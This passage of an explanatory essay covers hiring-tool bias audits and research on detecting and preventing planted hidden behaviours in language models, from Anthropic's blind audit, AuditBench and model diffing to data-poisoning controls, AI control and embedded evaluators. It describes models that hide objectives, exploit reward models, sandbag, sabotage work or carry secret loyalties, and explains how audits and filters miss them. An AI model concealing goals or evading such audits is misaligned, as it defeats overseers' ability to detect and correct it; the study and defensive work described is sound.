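Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for published audits and had found 116 by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had found that nearly all the ratios in the early audits were above 0.8. These results are compatible because an audit with many ratios can easily include a low one even when low ratios are rare. If 4% of ratios are low and an audit reports 30 ratios, there is about a 70% chance that at least one is low.

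Many of the audits revealed little about how the tools affected real applicants. Some auditors used randomly generated scores, and another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit with little or no data about its own applicants.

Comparing scores with the median can also mislead. In the earlier example, where two groups' average scores differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, the published ratio would be about 0.82. But if the employer interviewed only the top scorers, the actual ratio of the groups' interview rates could be 0.63.

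In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's first two years of enforcing the law and called the system ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints but received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

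The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, though nobody has confirmed them all. Because all 32 companies had published audits, neither review could find employers that should have posted one and didn't.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It agreed to improve how it handles complaints and to get more technical help. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had found.

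Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consulting firm that conducts these audits, think enforcement may become more consistent. That seems optimistic, because applicants seldom know enough about the software to complain. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 draws on New York's law but requires notices rather than audits, although courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when someone sues (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

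### The people missing from the figures

An auditor can't calculate a group's selection rate without knowing who belongs to it, and many applicants don't state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the New York audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

To see how much this could matter, they calculated the highest and lowest rates that the people with missing data could produce. In the example where the tool selected 100 of 200 people from group A and 70 of 200 from group B, suppose another 50 applicants left the question blank. If all 50 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them, group B's selection rate would be 70/250, or 28%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 120/250, or 48%. The impact ratio could therefore be anything from 0.56 to 0.96.

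Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Small groups are hard to assess even with complete records. An auditor needs about 385 people from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, the employer must receive about 38,500 applications to have 385 from that group. New York's law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so many audits contain no ratios for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

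An audit can also miss people who belong to two groups at once. In this invented example, each cell shows how many people the tool selected out of 100:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 40 | 60 |
| Black | 60 | 40 |

The tool selects men, women, white people and Black people at the same 50% rate, so separate audits by race and sex would both find equal selection rates, a ratio of 1. But it selects Black women two-thirds as often as white women. New York's audits would catch this because they combine race with sex, but they don't cover age or disability. Splitting each of the 14 combinations of race and sex into five age bands would create 70 groups, and most would be too small to test.

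US investigators will also have less data. For six decades, the EEOC looked for signs of discrimination in companies' reports of their workers' race and sex. In December 2026, it voted 2–1 to stop requiring these reports (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*). Nobody could calculate selection rates from them, because they left out rejected applicants, but the EEOC could use them to help choose which employers to investigate.

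The 1978 guidelines gave employers another reason to keep records. If an employer had no data on the effects of its selection methods and employed unusually few people from a group, federal agencies could infer that those methods had an adverse impact. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The EEOC now plans to withdraw their interpretive parts, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The withdrawal would make it less risky for an employer that would rather not know how its software treats each group to keep no records.

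## How can a deliberate, hidden position be detected?

The tests for accidental positions work best when a position affects many decisions. If a model routinely marks down older applicants, a few hundred applications can be enough to reveal it. Someone who wants to hide a planted position has a reason to confine it to a few situations, where ordinary testing is unlikely to find it.

Suppose a chatbot misbehaves on one input in 100,000. The chance that n random tests include at least one such input is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, or about 9.5% for 10,000 tests. For a 95% chance, an examiner would need about 300,000 tests, and would then have to spot roughly three bad answers among them. At that rate, a chatbot that answers ten million questions a day misbehaves about 100 times a day. If the behaviour depends on a phrase that nobody types by chance, even millions of random tests will probably miss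 it.

Comparing groups doesn't help much either. Suppose someone sets a hiring tool to reject former employees of one trade union, and 20 of 20,000 applicants worked there. Even if the tool would otherwise have accepted half of them, its overall selection rate falls by only 0.05 percentage points, and the impact ratios for race and sex barely change. An examiner who suspected the union rule could expose it with a handful of paired applications, so most of the difficulty is in knowing what to test for.

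A secret loyalty is an undisclosed tendency to serve a particular actor. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box audits found nothing when a loyalty was planted in a model until the auditors knew whom the model served, and even then detection rose only modestly.

### Anthropic's blind audit

Researchers can measure how well an audit works only if they know what it should find, so they plant a position in a model themselves and ask colleagues who don't know what it is to look for it. Much of the later research builds on an exercise of this kind in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

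One team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, which imitate human raters and grade a chatbot's answers during post-training. The team invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it, and trained the model to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits. It didn't reveal this objective when asked.

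Four other teams then investigated the model. After some open-ended exploration, they learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that could study a representative sample of the training data found the answer, while the fourth, which had no training data, failed.

Among other approaches, the teams chatted with the model, wrote the first words of its answers for it, and asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They made their breakthrough when they found the small set of training documents that described the reward models' supposed mistakes. A team could then read the full list of mistakes or ask the model about them.

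On the most successful team, a single researcher found those documents in 90 minutes with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts. If h is the vector of activity at some point in a text, the tool approximates it as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where each d is a fixed direction, called a *feature*, and most of the f values are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active. This researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", browsed the active features, and found one that responded to documents about reward models' mistakes.

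This first seemed to extract knowledge that the model was withholding. But Anthropic later found that searching the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence, a *semantic search*, worked equally well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly, so nobody needed to look inside the model to connect them.

Inspecting the model's internals worked better than searching for similar texts when the auditor had fewer clues. If an auditor knows only that the model put chocolate in an omelette, a search for similar texts finds more recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward models' mistakes. The researchers could also turn those features on and off, which showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

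Four teams are too few to rank the methods, and the teams differed in more than their access to data. They also knew that something was wrong with the model, while an auditor of a commercial product usually doesn't know that. Anthropic cautions that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real model's fault.

In July 2025, Anthropic tried the same exercise with AI auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single AI auditor found the objective 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many auditors in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this test while developing the auditors, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

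Some of the methods were also fragile. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the test model using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Asking the original model to write the user's side of a conversation had revealed something useful in 1.2% of attempts, and asking it to complete a third-person description of an assistant had done so in 11.4%. Both methods almost never worked on the replica. One internal feature became active whenever the replica exploited a reward model's mistake. But in ordinary Llama that feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who found it might not have understood its significance.

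### AuditBench

One tool can outperform another on a single test model by luck. To compare tools more fairly, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) uses 56 test models, made by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others appear only on certain subjects or with certain people. For example, one model slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

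An AI investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, then wrote ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. The table shows some of the results.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
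| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User persona, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Internal changes meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In *text completion*, the model continues the opening of an ordinary document without the chat format, as it did in pre-training. It may then write things that it would withhold as an assistant. *Prefilling* means writing the first words of the model's answer, so that it has to continue from there.

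With the *user persona* tool, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model that favoured Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator compared how it treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism. With this tool and a helper, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely did so with chat alone, and none of the internal-inspection tools helped.

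Those tools included sparse autoencoders and *activation oracles* (models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words). The tools did help with some behaviours. One test model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Text completion with a helper still did slightly better, with 15.

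Several tools produced good evidence, but the investigator failed to use it. When it had text completion without a helper, it didn't try the tool at all in two-thirds of runs, and it succeeded no more often than with chat alone. Its success rate improved when a helper model automatically wrote a wide variety of openings and returned all the results.

Other tools misled the investigator. The changes meant to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. It also misread sound evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

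These failures are partly due to the investigator, Haiku 4.5, which is one of Anthropic's smaller models. A stronger model or an experienced person might find more with the same tools. But ten guesses is generous. Every model in the benchmark also had something to find, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a normal model.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They trained some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, probably because it elicits the same kind of text, but its gains on the other models were modest. Averaged across all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had been trained on conversations and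 were the least likely to confess. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone.

An auditor facing a real planted position won't know which of these groups it resembles, so the 58.0% figure is more useful for comparing tools than for estimating how many hidden positions an audit would catch.

### What training data can reveal

The three successful teams in the blind audit all relied on training data, which can also provide evidence of intent. If a chatbot favours one company and an examiner finds thousands of similar documents praising that company, all added on the same day from the same source, the favouritism is unlikely to be accidental.

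Outsiders seldom see a model's training data, and searching it requires some idea of what to look for. The data may also look harmless, because a model can pick up another model's preferences from text that never mentions them, an effect known as subliminal learning. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, used this effect to create models with a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta, using training text that mentioned neither.

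### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed instead of examining everything the model does. This is often possible with open models, because companies adapt them from versions anyone can download.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of doing this on a small Qwen model in which they had planted five backdoors. Their best method starts with the weights. For a given part of the model, let W₀ be the table of weights before fine-tuning and W₁ the table afterwards. The method calculates the difference,

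D = W₁ − W₀,

and finds the few directions u in which that difference has the strongest effect on the model's internal activity. It then translates each direction into words by calculating

s = UJu.

Here J estimates how activity at that point affects the model's final layer, and U converts the final layer's activity into a score for every word in the vocabulary. If someone had trained the model to bring up whales, "whale" should have one of the highest scores.

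This method ranked a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, without using the trigger or the training data. That is impressive, but Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for. An auditor wouldn't know the word in advance and would have to recognise it among many lists of words.

They also trained comparison models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One method that was good at finding triggers ranked them just as highly in these harmless models. It had detected that the model had seen the phrase in training, which doesn't prove there is a backdoor. None of the methods resisted every attempt to evade it. There is also a theoretical limit, since no efficient test can find certain planted behaviours.

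Talaei and colleagues exaggerate the change until an ordinary audit can find it. They add a small set of adjustable numbers to the original model (for example, 4 million for a model with 3 billion weights) and train only those numbers to make it imitate the suspect model. So few numbers can't capture every difference between the two models, so training tends to capture the most consistent one, which may be the hidden preference. The adapted model then shows that preference much more obviously.

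This raised the share of sessions in which Petri found the problem from 37% to 70% for the owl preference and from 33% to 100% for Fanta. A second automated auditor also improved, from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta. Training a larger set of numbers, or the whole model, helped much less with Fanta and made Petri worse at finding the owl preference.

Talaei and colleagues think their method works well partly because it resembles the way they planted the preferences. They got similar results in some other settings, but they also gave Petri instructions tailored to finding preferences. An auditor who didn't know what kind of problem to look for would probably do worse.

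An auditor who has no earlier version of a model can compare the model with another company's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a tool that describes two models with a common set of features, plus some reserved for each model. Without specifying what to look for, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When they changed the strength of these features, the models' answers changed as expected. In a simulation where they knew the real differences, their tool found more of them than earlier versions of the tool did, but it usually raised more false alarms.

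This comparison can't distinguish a deliberate position from an accidental one, because the tool detects both in the same way. Given China's rules for public chatbots, someone may well have put the first feature there on purpose. The second could simply come from American web pages.

The same is true of comparing versions of one model, because an overlooked batch of bad data, like the poisonous fish recipes in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, can produce what looks like a backdoor. But a developer that saves copies of the model throughout training can narrow down when a position entered it. Investigators can then check who changed what during that period, much as xAI traced one of Grok's outbursts to a prompt edit.

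### Newer tools that retrain the model

Several tools from 2026 expose a hidden behaviour by training the suspect model, or a copy of it, a little further. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, collected answers to ordinary chat questions from 14 of the AuditBench models and trained fresh copies of Llama on those answers. When a prompt pressed the models directly about hidden behaviour, the confession rate averaged 22% for the originals and 65% for the copies. With a neutral prompt, the rates were 4% and 16%.

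The confessions also helped an AI auditor that wasn't told what the hidden behaviour was. From three replies to direct questions, it identified at least the topic of the behaviour 78% of the time for the copies and 38% for the originals.

The copies seem to have acquired the behaviours mainly through subliminal learning, since removing every answer that displayed the behaviour made little difference. Subliminal learning can therefore help to expose a harmful position as well as spread one. But Prasanna and colleagues trained their copies with LoRA, and according to Nief and colleagues, subliminal learning depends on that fine-tuning method. The gains were also much smaller when the copy was a smaller Llama model, or when the original had learned to put up more resistance to confessing.

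False confessions were mostly rare. When the researchers repeated the process with a normal model, the copy confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviours no more than 1.5% of the time. For the other two, self-promotion and seeking an emotional bond with the user, the rate was 16.5%.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Introspection Adapters*. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained a single add-on, called an introspection adapter, that makes each model describe its own. They then attached it to models not used in its training. The AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with this add-on. Shenoy and colleagues compared this with 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the advantage is only about one percentage point.

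With the add-on, the replica of the blind-audit model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with only two without it. It never revealed the objective behind them, which was to please reward models, so an auditor would have had a list of odd behaviours without an explanation for them.

The add-on also raises many false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models that deliberately underperform, and 33.0% of the answers mentioned such behaviour. So did 15.8% of the answers from similar test models without it. If an auditor initially estimates that one model in 100 underperforms on purpose, a single such answer should raise the estimated chance for the tested model only to about one in 50.

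Other researchers measure how easily a model learns the suspected behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of bad behaviour but let only a small share of the adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the tendency should need less change to show it. They calculate

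R = (behaviour score after limited training) / (behaviour score after full training),

and a high R for one behaviour, but not for others, suggests that the model already had it.

They first tested this on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Limited training distinguished these models from normal ones, which ten ways of questioning them failed to do. They also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the numbers free to change, R was 0.64 for this false claim. It was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, and a large earlier search had found no prompts that led the model to do either. Apparently nobody planted the false claims, so the method can work on faults that arise by accident as well as on planted ones.

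Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often their method misses a behaviour or wrongly reports one. An auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but must already suspect the behaviour to write the examples. That is a serious limitation when nobody has thought of the position.

### Are planted test models realistic?

Nearly all these success rates come from models that researchers altered on purpose. Such models may be easier or harder to catch than real ones, and both views have some merit.

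Hidden positions may be easier to detect in test models because researchers usually plant them through brief, narrow training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. A position that built up over months of ordinary training could be more diffuse. Prasanna and colleagues also point out that none of the test models can reliably recognise an audit and behave well throughout it, which a more capable model might do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that methods for understanding models' internals have fallen behind the models' abilities.

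But test models could also be harder to catch than real ones, because researchers train many of them specifically to resist the usual questions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes Chinese open models as a more natural test. These models withhold or deny facts they evidently learned about politically sensitive subjects, though some of their answers still contain the truth. They are good for testing how to extract a known secret, but not for testing whether auditors could discover an unexpected one, because the auditors already know which subjects to ask about.

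The closest thing to a realistic trial used Anthropic's pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two normal versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who had two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly.

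The automated auditor alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result shows that the audit can catch careless sabotage. The normal versions also behaved worse than publicly released Claude models, which made the task harder than usual.

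Experience with released models is less encouraging. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found. If an audit can miss a serious fault that nobody tried to hide, it could certainly miss one that a skilled insider hid. The argument that test models are too easy to catch therefore seems stronger, at least for a determined attacker. A careless attacker's model might be easier to catch than AuditBench's hardest models.

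This uncertainty affects how much we can rely on a clean audit. Suppose an auditor starts with a 1% suspicion that a model has a planted position, and that the audit never accuses a normal model. If the audit catches 58% of planted positions, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 0.4%. If it catches only 22%, the suspicion falls to about 0.8%. Nobody yet knows which rate is closer to the truth for a position someone planted in earnest.

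## What stops a deliberate position from being put in?

A planted position can remain a serious possibility even after an audit finds nothing, so developers also need to make positions hard to plant. Suppose an engineer at an AI company owns shares in a web-hosting firm and wants the company's assistant to recommend that firm. The engineer prepares 15,000 customer-service conversations for post-training. In 300 of them, a small business asks about hosting and the assistant suggests the firm. The company has several chances to stop the file before it affects a released model.

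### From a proposal to a trained model

Limited access is the first obstacle. If only a few people can change the post-training data, an engineer outside that group has to persuade one of them to add the file. In their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, Banerjee and Aarne say that post-training data is mainly a route for insiders, because most of it comes from private sources. They think developers probably vet it less carefully than web text, where they expect attacks. An insider may also be able to study the filtering software and write examples that pass it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest dividing the filters among several teams so that one person can't learn how all of them work.

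The next control is *provenance*, a record of where each example came from. It lists the address and date of web text, and the model that produced any machine-written text. If the engineer generated the conversations with a model that already favoured the hosting firm, subliminal learning could pass on that preference, and the model's name in the record might be the only warning.

Software also filters the data, but a filter has to be extremely accurate to stop a determined attacker. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If a filter catches 99.9% of planted text, the attacker needs 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. This assumes that a much larger model would need no more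 planted text than the models in the experiment. Developers can also add known bad examples, or *canaries*, to check that nobody has weakened the filter.

A second person, not chosen by the engineer, should then approve the dataset. If this reviewer reads 50 of the 15,000 conversations at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the 300 slanted ones is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But one recommendation of a real hosting firm looks ordinary, so the reviewer could read it and still approve the file. Counting company names would work better, because 300 mentions of one firm and none of its rivals would be hard to explain.

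Each step should leave an entry in a log that nobody can secretly rewrite. One common method uses a *hash function* H, which turns any file into a short string of characters, its hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. The hash of each log entry eₖ also depends on the hash before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ).

If the engineer deletes the entry that shows who added the dataset, the later hashes no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should keep copies of recent hashes where that person can't reach them. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storage that lets people write data once but never change it. A log won't stop the engineer from adding the dataset, but it makes the engineer more likely to be caught.

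### From a trained model to a released one

Someone could also replace the finished model with a slanted copy without changing the data. To prevent this, the developer calculates a hash of the approved weights and *signs* it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the hash came from the developer. Before release, at least two people should confirm that the model going to customers matches the signed version. They should also log who approved it, what tests it passed and how it is meant to behave. The company can repeat the comparison later on the model it is running.

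Signing comes too late to stop the hosting data. If the reviewers missed that data, the company signs a slanted model, and the signature is still valid. Hashes are also less useful during training because the weights keep changing, so there is no approved version to compare them with. A developer could save a snapshot of the weights at every step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to need too much storage. They see more promise in training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly, though this will take further research.

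System prompts are easier to control because people can read them. Software that blocked any edit without a second person's approval would probably have stopped the change that made Grok post about South Africa in May 2025. Publishing the prompt also lets people outside the company review it, just as publishing a specification lets them review the rules behind the training.

Publishing a prompt doesn't help much if the company runs a different one. Users can't inspect the prompt on the company's servers, so someone with access to those servers would have to confirm that the two match.

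Colleagues may notice what these controls miss, such as an engineer who keeps asking for more hosting examples. Whether they report it depends partly on who receives the complaint. If the engineer's manager asked for the data, reporting it to that manager is useless, so staff need another route, such as the company's board or an outside body. They also need protection from the kind of retaliation the two lecturers at St George's faced.

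If a planted position reaches customers, they can still limit the damage. One approach, called *AI control*, is to use a model on the assumption that it may be compromised, for instance by monitoring its output, giving it only narrow tasks and isolating it from important systems. Customers can also buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. These measures work better against sabotage than against a slight commercial slant, because a monitor built to catch malicious code is unlikely to flag a hosting recommendation.

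### Which measures need the most work?

Banerjee and Aarne divide the defences into infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing and AI control. They judge all four to be significantly underdeveloped, with AI control the least developed. They know of no technique that detects the data used in subliminal learning attacks. They also describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the planted examples even when researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

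Many of the security measures also slow down ordinary work, so companies have a commercial reason to neglect them. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to help in four ways:

- US intelligence agencies would test developers' security, while private firms tried to poison their models.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary security guidance.
- The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where developers and security agencies could share warnings.
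- Government research agencies would fund work on detecting planted behaviour, securing infrastructure and controlling models.

The trial attacks seem especially useful because they would show how often a skilled attacker gets through. The guidance would be weaker, since a company could ignore it.

### Which controls also prevent accidents?

Several of these controls are worth having even if every employee is honest. Provenance records can reveal gaps in the data, a second reader may notice a batch of insecure code, and users may spot a badly worded instruction in a published prompt. Logs help engineers trace mistakes as well as attacks.

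Write-once storage, secret filters and checks on employees' loyalties mainly guard against someone putting a position in on purpose. Signing does too, although it can also stop someone from releasing the wrong file by mistake. Dividing the filters among teams could cause accidents, because fewer people would understand how the parts fit together. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that dividing them could make the filters worse and concentrate power among the few people who understand them.

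A second approval helps little when both reviewers answer to the person who wants the position planted, or when they share a blind spot. At the first company in the opening example, two managers who trusted its past hiring decisions would both have approved the training data.

### Who checks the people in charge?

Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. They cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a warning about power without accountability. If the chief executive wanted the assistant to recommend the hosting firm, he or she could order the reviewers to approve the engineer's file at every check.

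Outside evaluators who work inside the company could make it harder to put in a position deliberately. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. An outsider who tests only the released model can't tell whether anyone reviewed the training data.

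Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

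Anthropic had more power under earlier terms, when it could have vetoed a review that Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR. They disclosed this in the review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though Anthropic made no redactions.

Redactions can still remove a great deal of evidence. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving and how much AI was contributing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from the same work, says that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers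 therefore know when evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November 2026, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Their access varies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's internal alignment tests and says Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the work.

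Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its terms, which don't let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This limits Apollo as a channel for staff concerns. If an employee described an order to slant a model and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo might be able to publish only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

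Critics doubt that even Anthropic's arrangement amounts to real oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last objection seems the strongest, because Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners who work inside banks, and a bank can't simply dismiss its examiners.

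Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk about auditing because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Her concern applies less to simpler checks, such as confirming that two people approved a dataset or that the running model matches the signed one.

These evaluators are also mainly looking for a different problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for models that try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might do neither, since it would be behaving as the person in charge intended. The evaluators could still come across the loyalty in the training data, but they would be more likely to if someone had asked them to look for it.

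### An evaluator that answers to Congress

Governments can require more access than a company chooses to give, but they may also want models to favour them. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, argues that the executive branch can't be trusted to find loyalties to itself. Its agencies have good reason to look for a model that secretly serves a developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for one that serves the president or another senior official.

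The executive branch also has power over the developers because it buys their products, controls export licences for the chips they need and enforces antitrust law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. FAI points out that officials wouldn't have to ask for anything improper, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. Its precedent for more direct pressure is the Biden administration's efforts to make social networks remove posts about the pandemic. Two courts found that these efforts were probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed those rulings without deciding that question.

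FAI proposes that Congress create an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, or in a new, similarly independent body. The evaluator would have legal authority to test both the models the government uses and the commercial versions behind them. It would report to Congress and publish its results where possible.

This would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but members of Congress have interests too. A majority from the president's party might not want to find that a system is loyal to the president, and a hostile majority might be too eager to announce that it is. Banerjee and Aarne warn that government assessments of ideological bias easily become political. The evaluator's findings would be easier to defend if it looked for undisclosed instructions, planted data and triggers, and did not try to judge neutrality.

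FAI itself warns that the access an evaluator needs to inspect a model can also help someone influence it. Its warning is about the executive branch, but a congressional evaluator could put the same kind of pressure on developers. Giving the evaluator read-only access to copies of the weights and training records would reduce the risk of direct tampering, but it wouldn't stop a company from adjusting its model to please the evaluator.

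FAI also hopes that developers will cooperate, because a company pressured to plant a loyalty could truthfully reply that evaluators would catch it. Audits still miss too many planted behaviours for that reply to be true, but even a moderate chance of exposure might deter some officials.

FAI acknowledges that Congress moves slowly, so it wants independent researchers to start auditing commercial models now. Congressional offices largely use the same products as the public, so researchers can test Congress's tools without a new law. But without a developer's cooperation, researchers can run only black-box audits on most of the leading models, and those audits are poor at finding a narrow loyalty.

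## How do courts and regulators tell an accident from a decision?

An audit can show that a lender's software rejects far more members of one group, but a court may also need to know whether anyone at the lender wanted that result. The court can rarely tell this from the software's outputs, because a lender that redlines a postcode and one that applies an ordinary cut-off can approve exactly the same people.

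How much a piece of evidence e helps depends on how much more likely it is in a deliberate case than in an accidental one:

new odds of intent = old odds × P(e | deliberate) / P(e | accidental).

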